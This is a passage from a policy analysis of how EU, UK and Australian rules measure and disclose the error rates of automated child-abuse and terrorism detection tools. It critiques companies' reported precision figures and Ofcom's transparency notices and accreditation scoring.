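Meta's method changes Yubo's 2024 result from the worst to the best. Yubo suspended 7,720 accounts in 2023 and restored about 50, and it restored none in 2024. Google's trend reverses, since its own ratio halved between the two years but the number of accounts it reinstated rose from 10 to 19 while complaints fell from 297 to 216. LinkedIn's method would make Meta's 2023 figure 14 times as high.

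These recalculations are rough. The ones for Google use the number of accounts it reported to NCMEC, which may differ from the number it suspended, and nobody outside the companies knows why they restored particular accounts. The counts are also small at every company except Meta, so the fall in Google's own ratio, which reflects eight fewer mistakes, could be partly due to chance.

Meta's ratio is best read as a minimum, for the reasons given in the previous section. Users appealed against about 254,500 of the 3.6 million actions in 2023, or 7%, and Meta's figure counts the other 93% as correct. Many probably were, but some people will not contest a false accusation of this kind because they are ashamed or afraid of drawing more attention to it.

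The errors counted in these ratios also cause different harms. Yubo's errors are cases where a moderator looked at a conversation and took no action, and the user may never have known. In Meta's cases, the company had already acted against someone. Yubo's 13% rate could therefore represent less harm than a much lower rate of wrongful suspensions, though it still means that strangers looked at private conversations that required no action.

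LinkedIn reported an error rate of 0%, but this was calculated from zero divided by zero, which has no value. The company processed more than 24 million images from the EU in 2023 and identified two as abuse material. Its count for 2024 is also slightly inconsistent, because the European Commission lists one complaint for that year in its table of appeals and none in its table of errors. Microsoft was more candid, giving no rate but disclosing that it had reversed decisions connected with 34 items.

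### Why the companies did not use the form

The companies argued that the form arrived too late. The Commission adopted it on 25 November 2024, it took effect in mid-December, and reports for 2024 were due by 31 January 2025. The argument has some merit, because a company can't easily work out how many flagged items its staff reviewed in March if nobody kept count at the time. The Commission did not accept it as an excuse and concluded that the companies had "failed to comply" with their obligation for 2024.

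The regulation itself required error ratios for "the different technologies used", so the form's lateness doesn't explain why none of the five companies gave separate figures. Several had, or at least described, only one kind of tool, but Meta's single ratio covered millions of items and could mask a high error rate in one of its tools.

The first full year in which companies had the form was 2025, and their reports for that year were due by 31 January 2026. No official comparison of those reports appears to be public as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether companies used the form.

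Even the earlier reports were hard to obtain in one place, although the regulation requires companies to publish them. *Provider "reports on the processing of personal data"* (Meister, 2025) is a request for them that a journalist at the German news site netzpolitik.org made to the Commission on 4 December 2025 under the EU's access-to-documents rules. The Commission missed its own extended deadline before releasing all ten.

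The old form belonged to the expired regulation. Under the new regulation, the Commission had until the end of October 2026 to set a form, and the first company reports are due by 1 February 2027. The Commission could fix the worst flaw in the old formula by replacing A with C in the denominator and requiring companies to state how they chose the items they reviewed.

### One in 50 billion

Supporters of scanning can cite much lower error rates than any in the companies' reports. The best known is for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool. The European Commission puts the tool's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing described to the US Congress in 2019.

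The form's error rate is a share of flagged items, so it is not comparable with a false positive rate. Microsoft processed 21.3 billion items worldwide in 2023 and 2024. If each had a 1 in 50 billion chance of a false match, the expected number of false matches would be less than one, so false matches are unlikely to explain why Microsoft reversed its decisions on 34 items.

Errors in the hash database could explain some false positives. If someone has wrongly listed a lawful picture as abuse material, the tool will match every copy of it perfectly. Tests of the matching software won't reveal the mistake, but human reviewers can. The standard form sensibly has fields for how companies vet new hashes and check existing ones.

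The Commission does not keep this distinction clear in its conclusions. It writes that a small fraction of flagged material is not abuse material, and gives 1 in 50 billion as an example of how low the rate can be. But no company reported anything close to that as a share of its flagged items.

For new abuse material, the Commission cites a claim by Thorn, a child-protection organisation that builds detection tools, that its classifier can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The second figure does not follow from the first. A precision of 99% means 99 correct flags for every false one, and a 0.1% false positive rate means one false flag for every 1,000 innocent items. Both can be true only if at least 99 in every 1,099 test items, or 9%, are abuse material.

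Private messages contain far less abuse material. At Microsoft's rate of 2.7 per million, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false flags for every two or three correct ones, and precision would be around 0.3%. The real share of abuse material must be somewhat higher, since Microsoft counted only what it detected. Ordinary holiday pictures may also be easier to classify than the innocent items in Thorn's test, and a company would presumably choose a much stricter threshold. But the classifier would then miss more abuse material, and neither the 99% nor the 0.1% would describe its performance.

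Yubo's "accuracy rate" of 87% for grooming has the opposite problem, because it is only precision (the share of the tool's flags that are correct) but sounds like a measure of everything the tool does. The tool could still miss most grooming on the app.

### What the figures prove about proportionality

The scanning rules interfere with the privacy of everyone whose messages a company scans, so EU law requires them to be proportionate to their benefits. The European Commission had to assess whether they were. It found the available data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer", but said there were "no indications" that the rules were disproportionate.

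Both statements can be true, but the second is weak evidence that the scanning is proportionate. The reports omit misses, combine different tools and measure errors in three incompatible ways, so they would be unlikely to indicate that the scanning was disproportionate even if it was.

The Commission also found that human reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm flagged material as abuse. This is plausible for known images, but the only figures on reviewers' decisions about hash matches came from Google, whose tools flagged 3,410 items in two years. Meta acted on 5.1 million items and did not report how many of these its reviewers rejected. At Yubo, moderators took no action on between one in eight and one in five cases flagged as grooming.

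Evidence of the benefits is just as uneven. The Commission says that thousands of children were identified during the period, but many national figures include cases unrelated to scanning. Germany counted 19,344 children in 2024 without separating online from offline abuse. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, and reported six in a year when it received 18,276 reports. The Commission argues that a numerical standard for children rescued would be inappropriate because abuse harms each child so severely. That position is reasonable, but it means better statistics alone would not determine whether the benefits justify scanning.

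Danish police figures show how much work scanning creates for investigators, but they can't be used to calculate its precision. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, or 19%, down from 33% in 2022. The gap between reports and cases may partly reflect false alarms, but Swedish authorities point out that one police report can combine several reports about the same user, and that some reports concern material that is legal in Sweden. Police may also lack the staff or information to pursue a correct report.

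Privacy campaigners mostly object to the scanning itself. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, described voluntary scanning as "error-prone mass surveillance", as Euronews (2025) reported. EDRi opposes scanning the messages of people who aren't under suspicion. Its case doesn't rest on the error ratios, since even a perfect tool would have to examine everyone's messages. Even Meta's 0.32% doesn't reassure such critics, because it represents about 11,600 restored items in one year.

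The argument that scanning makes too many errors is strongest for unknown material and grooming, where software has to judge content it has never seen. In July 2026, 345 members of the European Parliament voted to ban scanning for unknown material and 346 to ban scanning for grooming. Both proposals had more support than opposition but fell short of the 360 votes required. If the bans had passed, companies could still have matched known images, for which the evidence of low error rates is better.

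Supporters of scanning worry more about abuse that goes undetected. NCMEC attributes part of the recent fall in reports to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse. Reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* recorded similar concerns about the 2026 lapse from Catherine de Bolle, head of Europol. The companies' error ratios do not measure how much abuse is missed. Neither does a fall in reports, since the amount of abuse and the number of duplicate reports can also change.

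Some claims on this side are too strong. The centre-right EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* attributed as many as 55,000 missed reports a day to the lapse. That is close to the number NCMEC received worldwide from all kinds of service in 2024, which was 19.85 million, or about 54,000 a day. Only about 2,600 a day concerned the EU, and about 940 of those came from chat, messaging or email services. Four large companies had also said they would continue voluntary measures.

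Negotiations on a permanent law continue, and the main open question is what kind of scanning it should require or allow. The companies' reports due in February 2027 could inform the negotiations if the new form produces comparable figures. The Commission's assessment is due by the end of January 2028, about two months before the temporary rules expire again.

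## What Ofcom can require services to publish

Under the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, the communications regulator Ofcom must send every large "categorised" service a yearly notice listing what its public transparency report has to contain. The Act sets no standard form or formula for reporting error rates. In principle, Ofcom could require one company to publish the precision and recall of its hate speech classifier, specify how to calculate them, and ask another company for different information.

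Ofcom published its register of categorised services in July 2026 and was still consulting on transparency notices in late November. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether any service has received a final notice, and no company appears to have published a report in response to one. Ofcom's questions about automated moderation are therefore still unknown.

### The powers and their limits

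Section 77 of the Act creates the notices, each of which must set out the information Ofcom wants, its format and the date of publication, according to Ofcom's *Online safety Transparency consultation* (2024). The company must then ensure its report is complete and accurate in all material respects. These powers seem wide enough for Ofcom to require a sample size and a margin of error beside each precision figure, which the EU template does not require.

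Ofcom can ask only about the subjects listed in Schedule 8 of the Act. For social networks and messaging services, these include:

- how much illegal content and content harmful to children the service carries
- how many users are assumed to have encountered it
- the systems the company uses to identify such content and deal with it

Schedule 8 doesn't mention precision or recall, but a question about a classifier's errors would fit under the part that covers a company's systems. Ofcom must also consider factors such as the company's capacity and number of users. A small company could reasonably object to labelling 100,000 posts to estimate its classifier's recall, but that objection would be harder for Meta to make.

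Section 78 requires Ofcom to publish guidance on how it will choose its questions, and to take that guidance into account when it uses its powers. Before writing the guidance, Ofcom had to consult those it considered appropriate from a list that includes service providers, children's representatives, human rights experts and the Information Commissioner. The list does not mention measurement specialists, though Ofcom may consult anyone else it considers appropriate.

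### What the guidance settles

Ofcom published the final guidance on 21 July 2025. It explains how Ofcom will choose the required information, work with companies and draw on their reports when writing its own, according to Ofcom's *Statement* (2025). Ofcom sets the specific requirements in the notices, so a company can't learn from the guidance alone which error rates it will have to publish.

According to Deloitte's *Online Safety Act transparency*, the notices will combine "core" questions, which can be repeated from year to year, with "thematic" ones, which vary. If Ofcom asks about the precision of automated moderation only as a thematic question in 2027, the 2028 reports will not show whether precision has improved.

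Companies see a draft before they receive the final notice. This should catch questions that a company can't answer, such as a request for figures by language from a service that doesn't record language. It also gives companies a chance to argue for easier questions. At an earlier stage, Ofcom's *Transparency*, a request for views that closed on 30 April 2026, asked civil society groups and the public what information they wanted services to publish. On 26 November, Ofcom's *Research, statistics and data* page carried news of another consultation, this one on the transparency notices themselves.

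Ofcom must also publish its own report at least once a year, covering industry patterns, trends and good practice. In its 2024 proposals, Ofcom planned to present companies' results side by side, to allow "some level of comparison", and to track changes over time where possible. To do both, it would have to ask several companies the same question and repeat it over time.

Ofcom expects publication itself to improve safety. Advertisers might move their budgets, investors might reconsider a company, and campaigners might press it to adopt a competitor's methods. The evidence for this comes from other industries and is mixed. Ofcom cites research in which Chinese firms cut emissions after a pollution transparency index was introduced, and American firms complied better with safety rules after the workplace regulator publicised violations elsewhere. It acknowledges that other studies found little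 or no effect.

The American example is also a rather generous comparison, because government inspectors had established those violations, whereas a company's own reviewers usually decide how many of its removals were mistakes. An advertiser who moves money to the platform with the highest published precision may only be rewarding the reviewers who are most lenient about mistaken removals.

### Which services must report

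Ofcom's *Register of categorised services and list of emerging Category 1 services* has 39 entries in three categories. Its user numbers are monthly averages for the UK.

| Category | Main conditions | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Recommends content and has over 34 million users, or over 7 million if users can also forward or share posts | 11 | TikTok, X, YouTube, Roblox |
| **2A** | Search engine with over 7 million users | 4 | Google Search, Bing, ChatGPT Search |
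| **2B** | Offers private messages between users and has over 3 million users | 24 | Discord, iMessage, eBay, Pornhub |

Category 1 includes seven of the eight social media platforms whose EU figures appear earlier. The register doesn't list the eighth, LinkedIn, in any category. LinkedIn may still be added, since Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) mention a limited number of unfinished assessments without naming the services.

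The thresholds depend on a service's size and features, not on how risky it is. A small forum full of illegal content has to deal with that content but doesn't have to publish a transparency report. Wikipedia is large enough to report in the EU but appears only on Ofcom's list of "emerging" Category 1 services, which imposes no additional duties.

The register also covers parts of some AI products. OpenAI must meet the extra duties for ChatGPT's search function, and Ofcom states that this is not a finding about the entire chatbot. For search services, Ofcom can require information only about the search engine. Its notices therefore probably cannot cover the safety filters on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, though they may cover the filters on ChatGPT's search results.

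### Why the first reports will come in 2027

In 2024, Ofcom hoped to send the first notices in mid-2025, but it needed a register first. It published the register on 10 July 2026, a year later than planned (Inforrm, *Law and media round up 13 July 2026*, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* attributes the delay to a legal challenge by the foundation behind Wikipedia.

The foundation had challenged the government's thresholds. The thresholds stayed in place when the case ended in August 2025, but Ofcom changed its plans in response to the judgment. It sent companies provisional decisions in March 2026 and considered their replies before completing the register.

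Ofcom now has until July 2027 to issue the first notices, but its own timetable is tighter. *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025) says all categorised services will have to publish their first reports by summer 2027. In 2024, Ofcom expected to give companies two to six months to prepare them. A company given six months to report by the end of August 2027 would need its notice by the end of February. Ofcom plans to begin publishing its own reports in 2028, more than four years after the Act became law.

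Appeals could delay some reports further. A company can appeal against its categorisation within a month of receiving the decision, and an appeal suspends the relevant extra duties until the tribunal resolves it. Meta is contesting WhatsApp's classification, according to InternetUA's *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story. If Meta has filed such an appeal, WhatsApp will not have to report until it is resolved.

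### The fight over a different kind of notice

Ofcom has already used another power to demand moderation data from three of these companies. Section 100 of the Act lets it send "information notices" requiring information for its own regulatory work. Companies send their answers to Ofcom, whereas they must publish their transparency reports.

Meta, TikTok and X received information notices from Ofcom in February 2026 asking for figures such as how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). All three companies challenged the demands in court.

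X called the notice the "most burdensome information request" it had received from any regulator. Meta objected that Ofcom wanted detailed information about seven of its services without a clearly defined purpose. TikTok argued that Ofcom had bypassed a separate monitoring regime (possibly transparency reporting) that had its own safeguards. Ofcom replied that it needed the data to judge whether the new rules were working, and that it had narrowed its request before the notices took effect.

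The High Court rejected the challenge on 30 October 2026. It found that the companies had not shown that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, as Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reported. It also rejected their arguments that Ofcom lacked the power to issue the notices and had made up its mind in advance, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026).

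The judgment should make companies more cautious about calling a request for moderation data excessive, but it doesn't settle what Ofcom can make them publish. A company might agree to give the regulator a figure in confidence but object to publishing it, for example because it would help people evade a filter. That objection would be reasonable for an exact threshold but much weaker for an overall precision figure, which would barely help anyone evade the filter.

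The figures mentioned in reports of the case would not reveal error rates anyway. A platform that removed 10,890 posts would give Ofcom the same total whether 8% or 98% of them broke the rules. The number of users who saw harmful content comes closer to measuring misses, but it depends on how the platform counts them. If the platform counts only viewers of posts it later identified as harmful, a worse filter could produce a lower number. A prevalence estimate from a random sample would avoid this problem.

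### Tailored questions or a fixed template

The main differences between the UK's notices and the EU template are as follows.

| | EU template | UK notices |
|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Most online intermediaries, except small ones | Services on Ofcom's register |
| **Measures of error** | Accuracy, precision and recall | Whatever Ofcom requires within Schedule 8 |
| **Method of calculation** | The company chooses and explains it | Ofcom could specify it |
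| **How questions change** | The Commission amends a regulation | Ofcom changes the next notice |
| **First reports** | February 2026 | Due by summer 2027 |

The services on the register differ too much for one set of questions to suit them all. They include a car marketplace, a fitness tracker, a food delivery app and several pornography sites. Recall for hate speech may be important at X, but Autotrader's users presumably have more to fear from fraudulent listings. WhatsApp and iMessage use end-to-end encryption, so their owners can't recheck a random sample of messages. Ofcom could instead ask them how often reviewers confirm users' reports, or how well any matching tool recognises altered copies in a test collection.

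Tailored questions also let a regulator follow up on strange answers. Under the UK system, Ofcom could use its next notice to ask YouTube which removals and violations it used to calculate a recall of 0.0015, ask Snapchat to explain its impossible combination of figures, and ask X how it chose the items it tested. The EU template has a field for such explanations, but the request is general and the same for every company, and a vague answer leads to no further question in the next report.

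Platforms' figures are hard to compare if Ofcom asks each for different information. If it asks one platform what share of its removals were not reversed after complaints and asks another to recheck a random sample, the same filter could score far higher on the first measure than on the second. Figures for all of one company's removals would also be hard to compare with figures for only another's fully automated ones.

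A common template does not solve this problem by itself, as the first EU reports showed. Companies' results are comparable if they measure the same thing in the same way, which depends more on the method than on the template. Ofcom could make results comparable with a single core question. For example, every Category 1 service could recheck 500 random UK removals made by software alone and publish how many were wrong. If 95% of removals were correct, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. The cost would be modest because Ofcom would not have to repeat the exercise for the EU's 24 official languages.

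Each company's reviewers would still be judging its own decisions, but Ofcom could presumably use its section 100 powers to obtain the sample and have someone else check it. The October judgment makes the threat of such a check more credible. The EU, by contrast, relies mainly on auditors whom the companies choose and pay.

The UK model depends much more than the EU's on the regulator's skill and persistence. The EU template requires companies to report precision and recall even if the Commission takes no interest in them. If Ofcom leaves automated moderation out of its notices, or asks only for a description of a company's tools, UK law gives the public no right to an error rate. Ofcom must also prepare dozens of notices every year for companies that know their own systems far better than it does. It might be tempted to reuse the same vague questions, which would combine the disadvantages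 of both systems.

Publishing the draft notices would reduce that risk. Before a question became final, researchers could point out that a company could answer it with a flattering but useless figure. They could also see whether Ofcom had replaced a demand for recall in the draft with a request for the number of removals in the final version.

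## The accuracy standards Ofcom sets for detection tools

UK law also governs which detection tools companies use and how well those tools must work, whether or not the public sees the results. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend hash matching for known illegal images. Under a November 2026 decision, they will also recommend tools that detect previously unidentified child abuse images. Ofcom can also order a company to use a particular tool against terrorism or child abuse content, provided the tool has met "minimum standards of accuracy", which the government published in September 2026.

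Ofcom's draft minimum standards are the most detailed of these rules, but they set no maximum false positive rate or minimum recall. They grade the evidence a tool's developer submits, so a tool that makes many mistakes could still score well if the developer has documented them thoroughly.

### Hash matching in the codes of practice

A company that follows Ofcom's codes counts as meeting the matching safety duties in the Online Safety Act. It may use other methods, but either way it must keep a written record of what it does.

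For child abuse images, the codes call for perceptual hash matching, which gives similar images similar fingerprints. The company chooses how close two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A looser setting catches more cropped or compressed copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. Under the codes, companies should strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall, taking into account the risk on their service and how many matches are false. The codes set no figure for either.

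Human moderators should then review an appropriate proportion of the matches, with more review where false matches are more likely. This spares moderators from viewing abuse images unnecessarily. But as with the EU's error ratios, it can distort the company's own figures unless moderators also review a random sample of all matches.

In May 2026, Ofcom decided to also recommend hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, using a database such as StopNCII. In November, it added terrorism content, widened the range of services that should look for known child abuse images, and made clear that pornography services with user uploads should do so too. The November measures still have to go through Parliament.

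A match is weaker evidence of a violation for these newer categories. A news programme may lawfully show part of a terrorist video, and an adult may have agreed to an intimate picture appearing on one website but not on another. The software can recognise the material correctly and still flag a permitted post. One respondent to an Ofcom consultation also complained of wrong entries in shared databases, including the one run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. Stricter matching would not fix either problem.

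### Tools for images nobody has identified before

The Act uses the term "proactive technology" for software that looks for harmful content without waiting for a report. Before recommending such a tool in a code, Ofcom must consider its accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias. The codes can't recommend using such tools on private messages.

In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that companies assess whether accurate and effective tools existed for detecting harms including fraud, illegal suicide content, grooming and child abuse images (Wired-Gov, *Ofcom sets out additional safety measures under the OSA regime*, 2025). Each company would have made its own assessment, so two companies could have reached opposite conclusions about the same classifier.

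The final decision, published on 16 November 2026, is narrower. Ofcom recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified child abuse images. It plans to consult in spring 2027 on tools for a broader range of harms. Its announcement gives no minimum precision or recall.

Starting with images is reasonable, since reviewers probably agree more often about whether a picture shows child abuse than about whether a conversation amounts to grooming. But classifiers for new images make more mistakes than hash matching, and an average error rate does not show which groups the mistakes affect. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of 1,000,000 lawful pictures, or 1,000. If 100,000 of the pictures show young-looking adults and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of those, they account for 500 of the false flags, which is half the total from a tenth of the pictures.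 A useful test for bias would therefore report both false positive rates and recall by group, since a classifier may also miss more abuse of some children than of others.

### When Ofcom can order a company to use a tool

Ofcom can send a company a "technology notice" requiring it to use an accredited tool, one that Ofcom or a body it appoints has found to meet the minimum standards. A notice about terrorism can cover only public content. A notice about child abuse can also cover private messages, and Ofcom can instead order the company to make its best efforts to develop or find a suitable tool, according to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026).

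Accreditation only makes a tool eligible for such an order. Before sending a notice, Ofcom must also:

- obtain a report from an independent expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person"
- warn the company and consider its response
- decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate, given the risk to free expression, privacy and journalism and whether a less intrusive measure would work

A notice requiring an accredited tool can last up to 36 months. As of February 2026, Ofcom had issued none, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, because the minimum standards did not yet exist.

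Ofcom sent ministers its advice on the standards on 8 May 2026. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September ("CSEA" stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse). In its announcement, the government said the standards follow Ofcom's advice and mentioned no changes to the draft. No tool appears to have received accreditation as of early December 2026.

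### What the audit examines

Accreditation is voluntary for developers. A developer first completes a form describing what the tool detects, which languages it handles, what output it produces and whether people need to review its results. The developer then answers questions and submits evidence for each answer. Ofcom's draft groups the assessment into 16 objectives under four principles.

| Principle | Objectives | What they cover | Weight in overall score |
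|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical performance** | 4 | Error rates, test data, reproducibility, comparison with expert judgment | 30% |
| **Fairness** | 3 | Bias, data processing, whether people can understand the tool's decisions | 30% |
| **Robustness** | 5 | Security, stability over time, failures, devices, attempts to fool the tool | 30% |
| **Maintainability** | 4 | Updates, quality assurance, data retention, customer feedback | 10% |

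"Accuracy" here covers much more than the share of correct decisions. Good procedures for deleting old data count towards it, for example. Most of the evidence about error rates falls under one objective, Performance Metrics.

For that objective, the false positive rate is the only measure Ofcom requires developers to report. Reporting recall is optional, though Ofcom lists the false negative rate, precision and several other measures as evidence it may expect.

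A false positive rate is a better compulsory measure than the error ratio that EU rules prescribe for companies scanning messages, because it doesn't depend on how common violations are. Ofcom can therefore use it to estimate how many lawful images a tool would wrongly flag on a particular service. If a service handles 10 million lawful images a day, a tool with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 100,000 of them, and one with a rate of 0.001% would wrongly flag 100. The estimate holds only if the lawful images in the test resemble those on the service.

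Without recall, a developer can improve the figure just by raising the tool's threshold. The draft requires results showing that the tool "is able to detect" the content, but in some sense that describes a tool that finds 20% of abuse images as well as one that finds 95%.

The draft questions also cover confidence scores. To earn full marks, a developer would have to show reliable scores for all relevant types of content and "accurate uncertainty estimation", and explain how it handles uncertain cases. This is close to requiring calibration, which the EU template does not address. Ofcom does not specify a calibration measure, so a developer could choose its own.

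Some developers have never seen the data behind their tools, which is understandable when the data consists of illegal images. If they give Ofcom a valid reason, it will leave the affected questions out of the score, which can include all those on bias and data processing. The fairness score would then depend entirely on whether people can understand the tool's decisions, and the tool could gain accreditation without any evidence that it treats different groups equally.

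### How the scoring works

The assessor gives each answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 if the evidence is missing or appears misleading. The score for an objective is:

Score = 100 × points earned / (5 × number of questions)

The assessor calculates the score for each principle in the same way, using all the questions under it. The overall score is the weighted average of the four principles. A tool must reach every one of these marks:

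| Level | Pass mark out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Performance Metrics objective** | 80 |
| **Each of the other 15 objectives** | 40 |
| **Each principle** | 60 |
| **Overall** | 60 |

The gap between 1 and 5 points makes it hard to pass with mediocre evidence. A developer that earned 1 point for every answer would score only 20. Ofcom made the rules stricter after its consultation by requiring a pass in every objective and setting the higher mark for Performance Metrics.

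But a tool can still get a passing score with a serious gap in its evidence. The first of the five questions on performance metrics in Ofcom's illustrative list asks for the tool's overall results, including the false positive rate. A developer with zero on that question and full marks on the other four would score 20 out of 25, or exactly 80%, and pass. Ofcom could presumably still refuse the tool, because the objective requires an evaluation of the false positive rate. It could remove the doubt by splitting the first question in two. A developer with no evidence on either part would then score 20 out of 30, or 67%, and fail.

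The other objectives can produce odd results too. With five questions, a developer that has excellent evidence on two questions and none on the other three scores 40 and passes, while a developer that has excellent evidence on one question and partial evidence on the other four scores 36 and fails.

The overall pass mark has no effect, because a tool that scores at least 60 on each principle can't have a weighted average below 60. The weights therefore never decide whether a tool passes. The number of questions matters more, because every question within a principle counts equally. An objective with ten questions has twice the influence of one with five. The questions are not part of the standards, and Ofcom can change them without asking ministers.

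### Why Ofcom chose an audit over testing

In December 2024, Ofcom proposed an audit for every tool, with independent performance testing as a possible second stage for those that passed. Ofcom or a contractor would have run all tools of the same kind on the same data and compared their results with benchmark thresholds, which would have set numerical limits for developers.

Ofcom dropped the testing stage in May 2026, citing legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). MLex called this a rejection "for now".

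Because developers apply voluntarily, the cost of testing matters more than it would in a compulsory scheme. Ofcom feared that expensive tests would deter developers from applying, and if no tool is accredited, it can't order any company to use one. Ofcom argues that this outcome would probably mean no applicant had a sufficiently accurate tool, but it could equally mean that developers with good tools saw no commercial reason to apply.

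Test data is a harder problem. The National Crime Agency, which leads the UK's work against serious organised crime, suggested that testing all tools on the same real abuse images could build trust in the results. It also asked who could lawfully supply, check and store the images. Ofcom noted that a realistic test set would be mostly harmless material, because most of what a tool scans in practice is harmless.

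These difficulties mainly affect tests of recall. A test of the false positive rate, the one measure Ofcom made compulsory, needs no illegal images, because the formula counts only permitted items. If Ofcom ran a tool on 300,000 varied, lawful pictures and it flagged none, Ofcom could be 95% confident that the tool's false positive rate for pictures of that kind was below about 0.001%. Ofcom would have to fix the threshold before the test. Someone would also have to check recall at the same threshold, because a tool that flags nothing would pass. An organisation that already holds abuse images lawfully could do this. Ofcom's reasons are therefore a better case for omitting a full test than for omitting testing altogether.

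Ofcom also rejected a compromise in which developers would run their own tests on data chosen by Ofcom. Videntifier, which supplies hash-matching technology, had suggested a standard test database. Ofcom replied that it would have "no straightforward way to know" whether developers had run such tests honestly, without extra processing to improve the results. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to the tests that developers now design and run for the audit, so it is a better argument for having someone else run the tests.

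The audit gives developers some reason to seek an outside check, because full marks for overall performance require independent verification. Results from limited data earn only 1 point. Ofcom doesn't specify in its published questions who should choose or pay the verifier. If the developer does both, the arrangement will have the same weakness as the EU's platform audits.

Another respondent pointed to the face recognition evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute tests developers' software on its own images and publishes the error rates. This shows that a public body can test commercial classifiers at scale, though the institute doesn't have to handle images that are illegal to possess.

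Before ordering a company to use a tool, Ofcom will consider "independent compatibility testing" on the service in question, and it expects to take the false positive rate into account. Such a test could be more informative than one during accreditation, because precision depends on what people post on that service. But Ofcom has promised only to consider testing, and by then the tool will already be accredited.

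### Other objections

Most of the opposition concerned privacy. According to Digital Policy Alert, the 2024 consultation drew more than 800 responses, 782 of them through a campaign by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. Campaigners said Ofcom should assess the risks of scanning itself, such as weaker encryption. X argued that end-to-end encrypted services cannot be scanned for specific content without compromising the encryption, and that Ofcom should not accredit tools for doing so. Several groups wanted accreditation to include a human rights assessment.

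Ofcom declined to exclude any type of technology. Its standards judge a tool "in the abstract", and it will weigh privacy and free expression when it considers a notice for a particular service, as the Act requires. Accreditation therefore gives little indication of how a tool would perform on someone's phone, where a company would probably have to run it if messages are encrypted. One respondent warned that tools may work less well on older and cheaper devices.

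Other respondents objected to using one set of standards for detecting both terrorism content and child abuse images. Terrorism content is harder to identify because definitions vary, databases are less standardised and context often determines whether a post is legal. Ofcom agreed that the tasks differ, but said that its standards are general enough for both. This is less convincing for error rates than for data security or software updates, because a false positive rate for terrorism depends heavily on whose definition the testers used.

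Even when a tool targets child abuse content, its developer and the service using it can disagree about what counts as a permitted item. One respondent gave the example of a classifier built to find sexual extortion, which might label a request for abuse images as "benign". The developer could count that as correct, because the request is not extortion, but a service relying on the tool to find child abuse would count it as a miss.

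Cyacomb, a company that makes detection tools, proposed that Ofcom accredit hash matching in general instead of each product. Ofcom refused, which seems right because two products can use the same method with very different matching settings. The National Crime Agency wanted Ofcom to assess the whole process, including human moderators, but Ofcom will assess only the tool. The tool's false positive rate may therefore overstate how many users mistakes would affect, if reviewers catch most false flags. It may also reflect little of the content missed because reviewers reject correct flags.

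Google asked Ofcom to accept measures that companies already calculate under the EU's Digital Services Act. Ofcom agreed that these could be useful evidence. Accepting them would save developers work, but after the first EU reports, Ofcom would need to ask how each company had calculated its measures.

### Who sees the error figures

None of these rules automatically gives the public an error rate.

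| Rule | Who decides whether the tool is good enough | Who sees its error figures |
|---|---|---|
| **Hash matching** | The company using it | The company, and Ofcom if it asks |
| **Tools for new child abuse images** | The company, under the 2025 proposal | The company, and Ofcom if it asks |
| **Tools for technology notices** | Ofcom or a body it appoints | The developer and the accreditor |

As of May 2026, Ofcom had not decided whether to accredit tools itself or appoint someone else to do it. Google warned that giving a third party details of detection systems would increase the risk of leaks, and wanted proof that any appointed body had no links to developers of detection tools.

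Ofcom must publish which tools are under consideration and which have passed in its yearly report on technology notices. The draft standards do not require it to publish the tools' scores or false positive rates. Two children's charities, the Internet Watch Foundation and the NSPCC, wanted accreditation to become a recognised public certificate. Ofcom replied that accreditation does not mean it has approved a tool or endorsed its use. Many buyers will probably miss this distinction if they see only a list of names.

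The draft standards also don't say whether a company that receives a warning about a technology notice can see the developer's test results. The company would need those results to argue that the tool would flag too many of its users' lawful messages.

Ofcom could use its transparency notices to make some figures public, by asking how often a tool's flags are wrong. But those notices can't compel an independent developer to publish its tool's test results, and they don't cover smaller services that use the same tool.

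## Disclosure powers in Australia and their limits in the United States

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has for years put detailed questions to named companies and published summaries of their answers, which Ofcom is only now preparing to do. eSafety asks which detection tools a company runs, on which parts of its service and in which languages. The published answers contain very little about how often the tools are wrong. In the United States, X has challenged state laws that require less detail than eSafety does, arguing that they force companies to speak on contested subjects. It won in California and has so far lost in New York.

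### What eSafety asks

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, the government sets "Basic Online Safety Expectations", such as taking reasonable steps to minimise child abuse material. eSafety can make a company report on how far it meets them, once or at regular intervals, and can specify the report's form. By mid-2026, eSafety had given 27 one-off notices and eight periodic ones and published eight reports, according to its *Log 207 Document Set* (2026).

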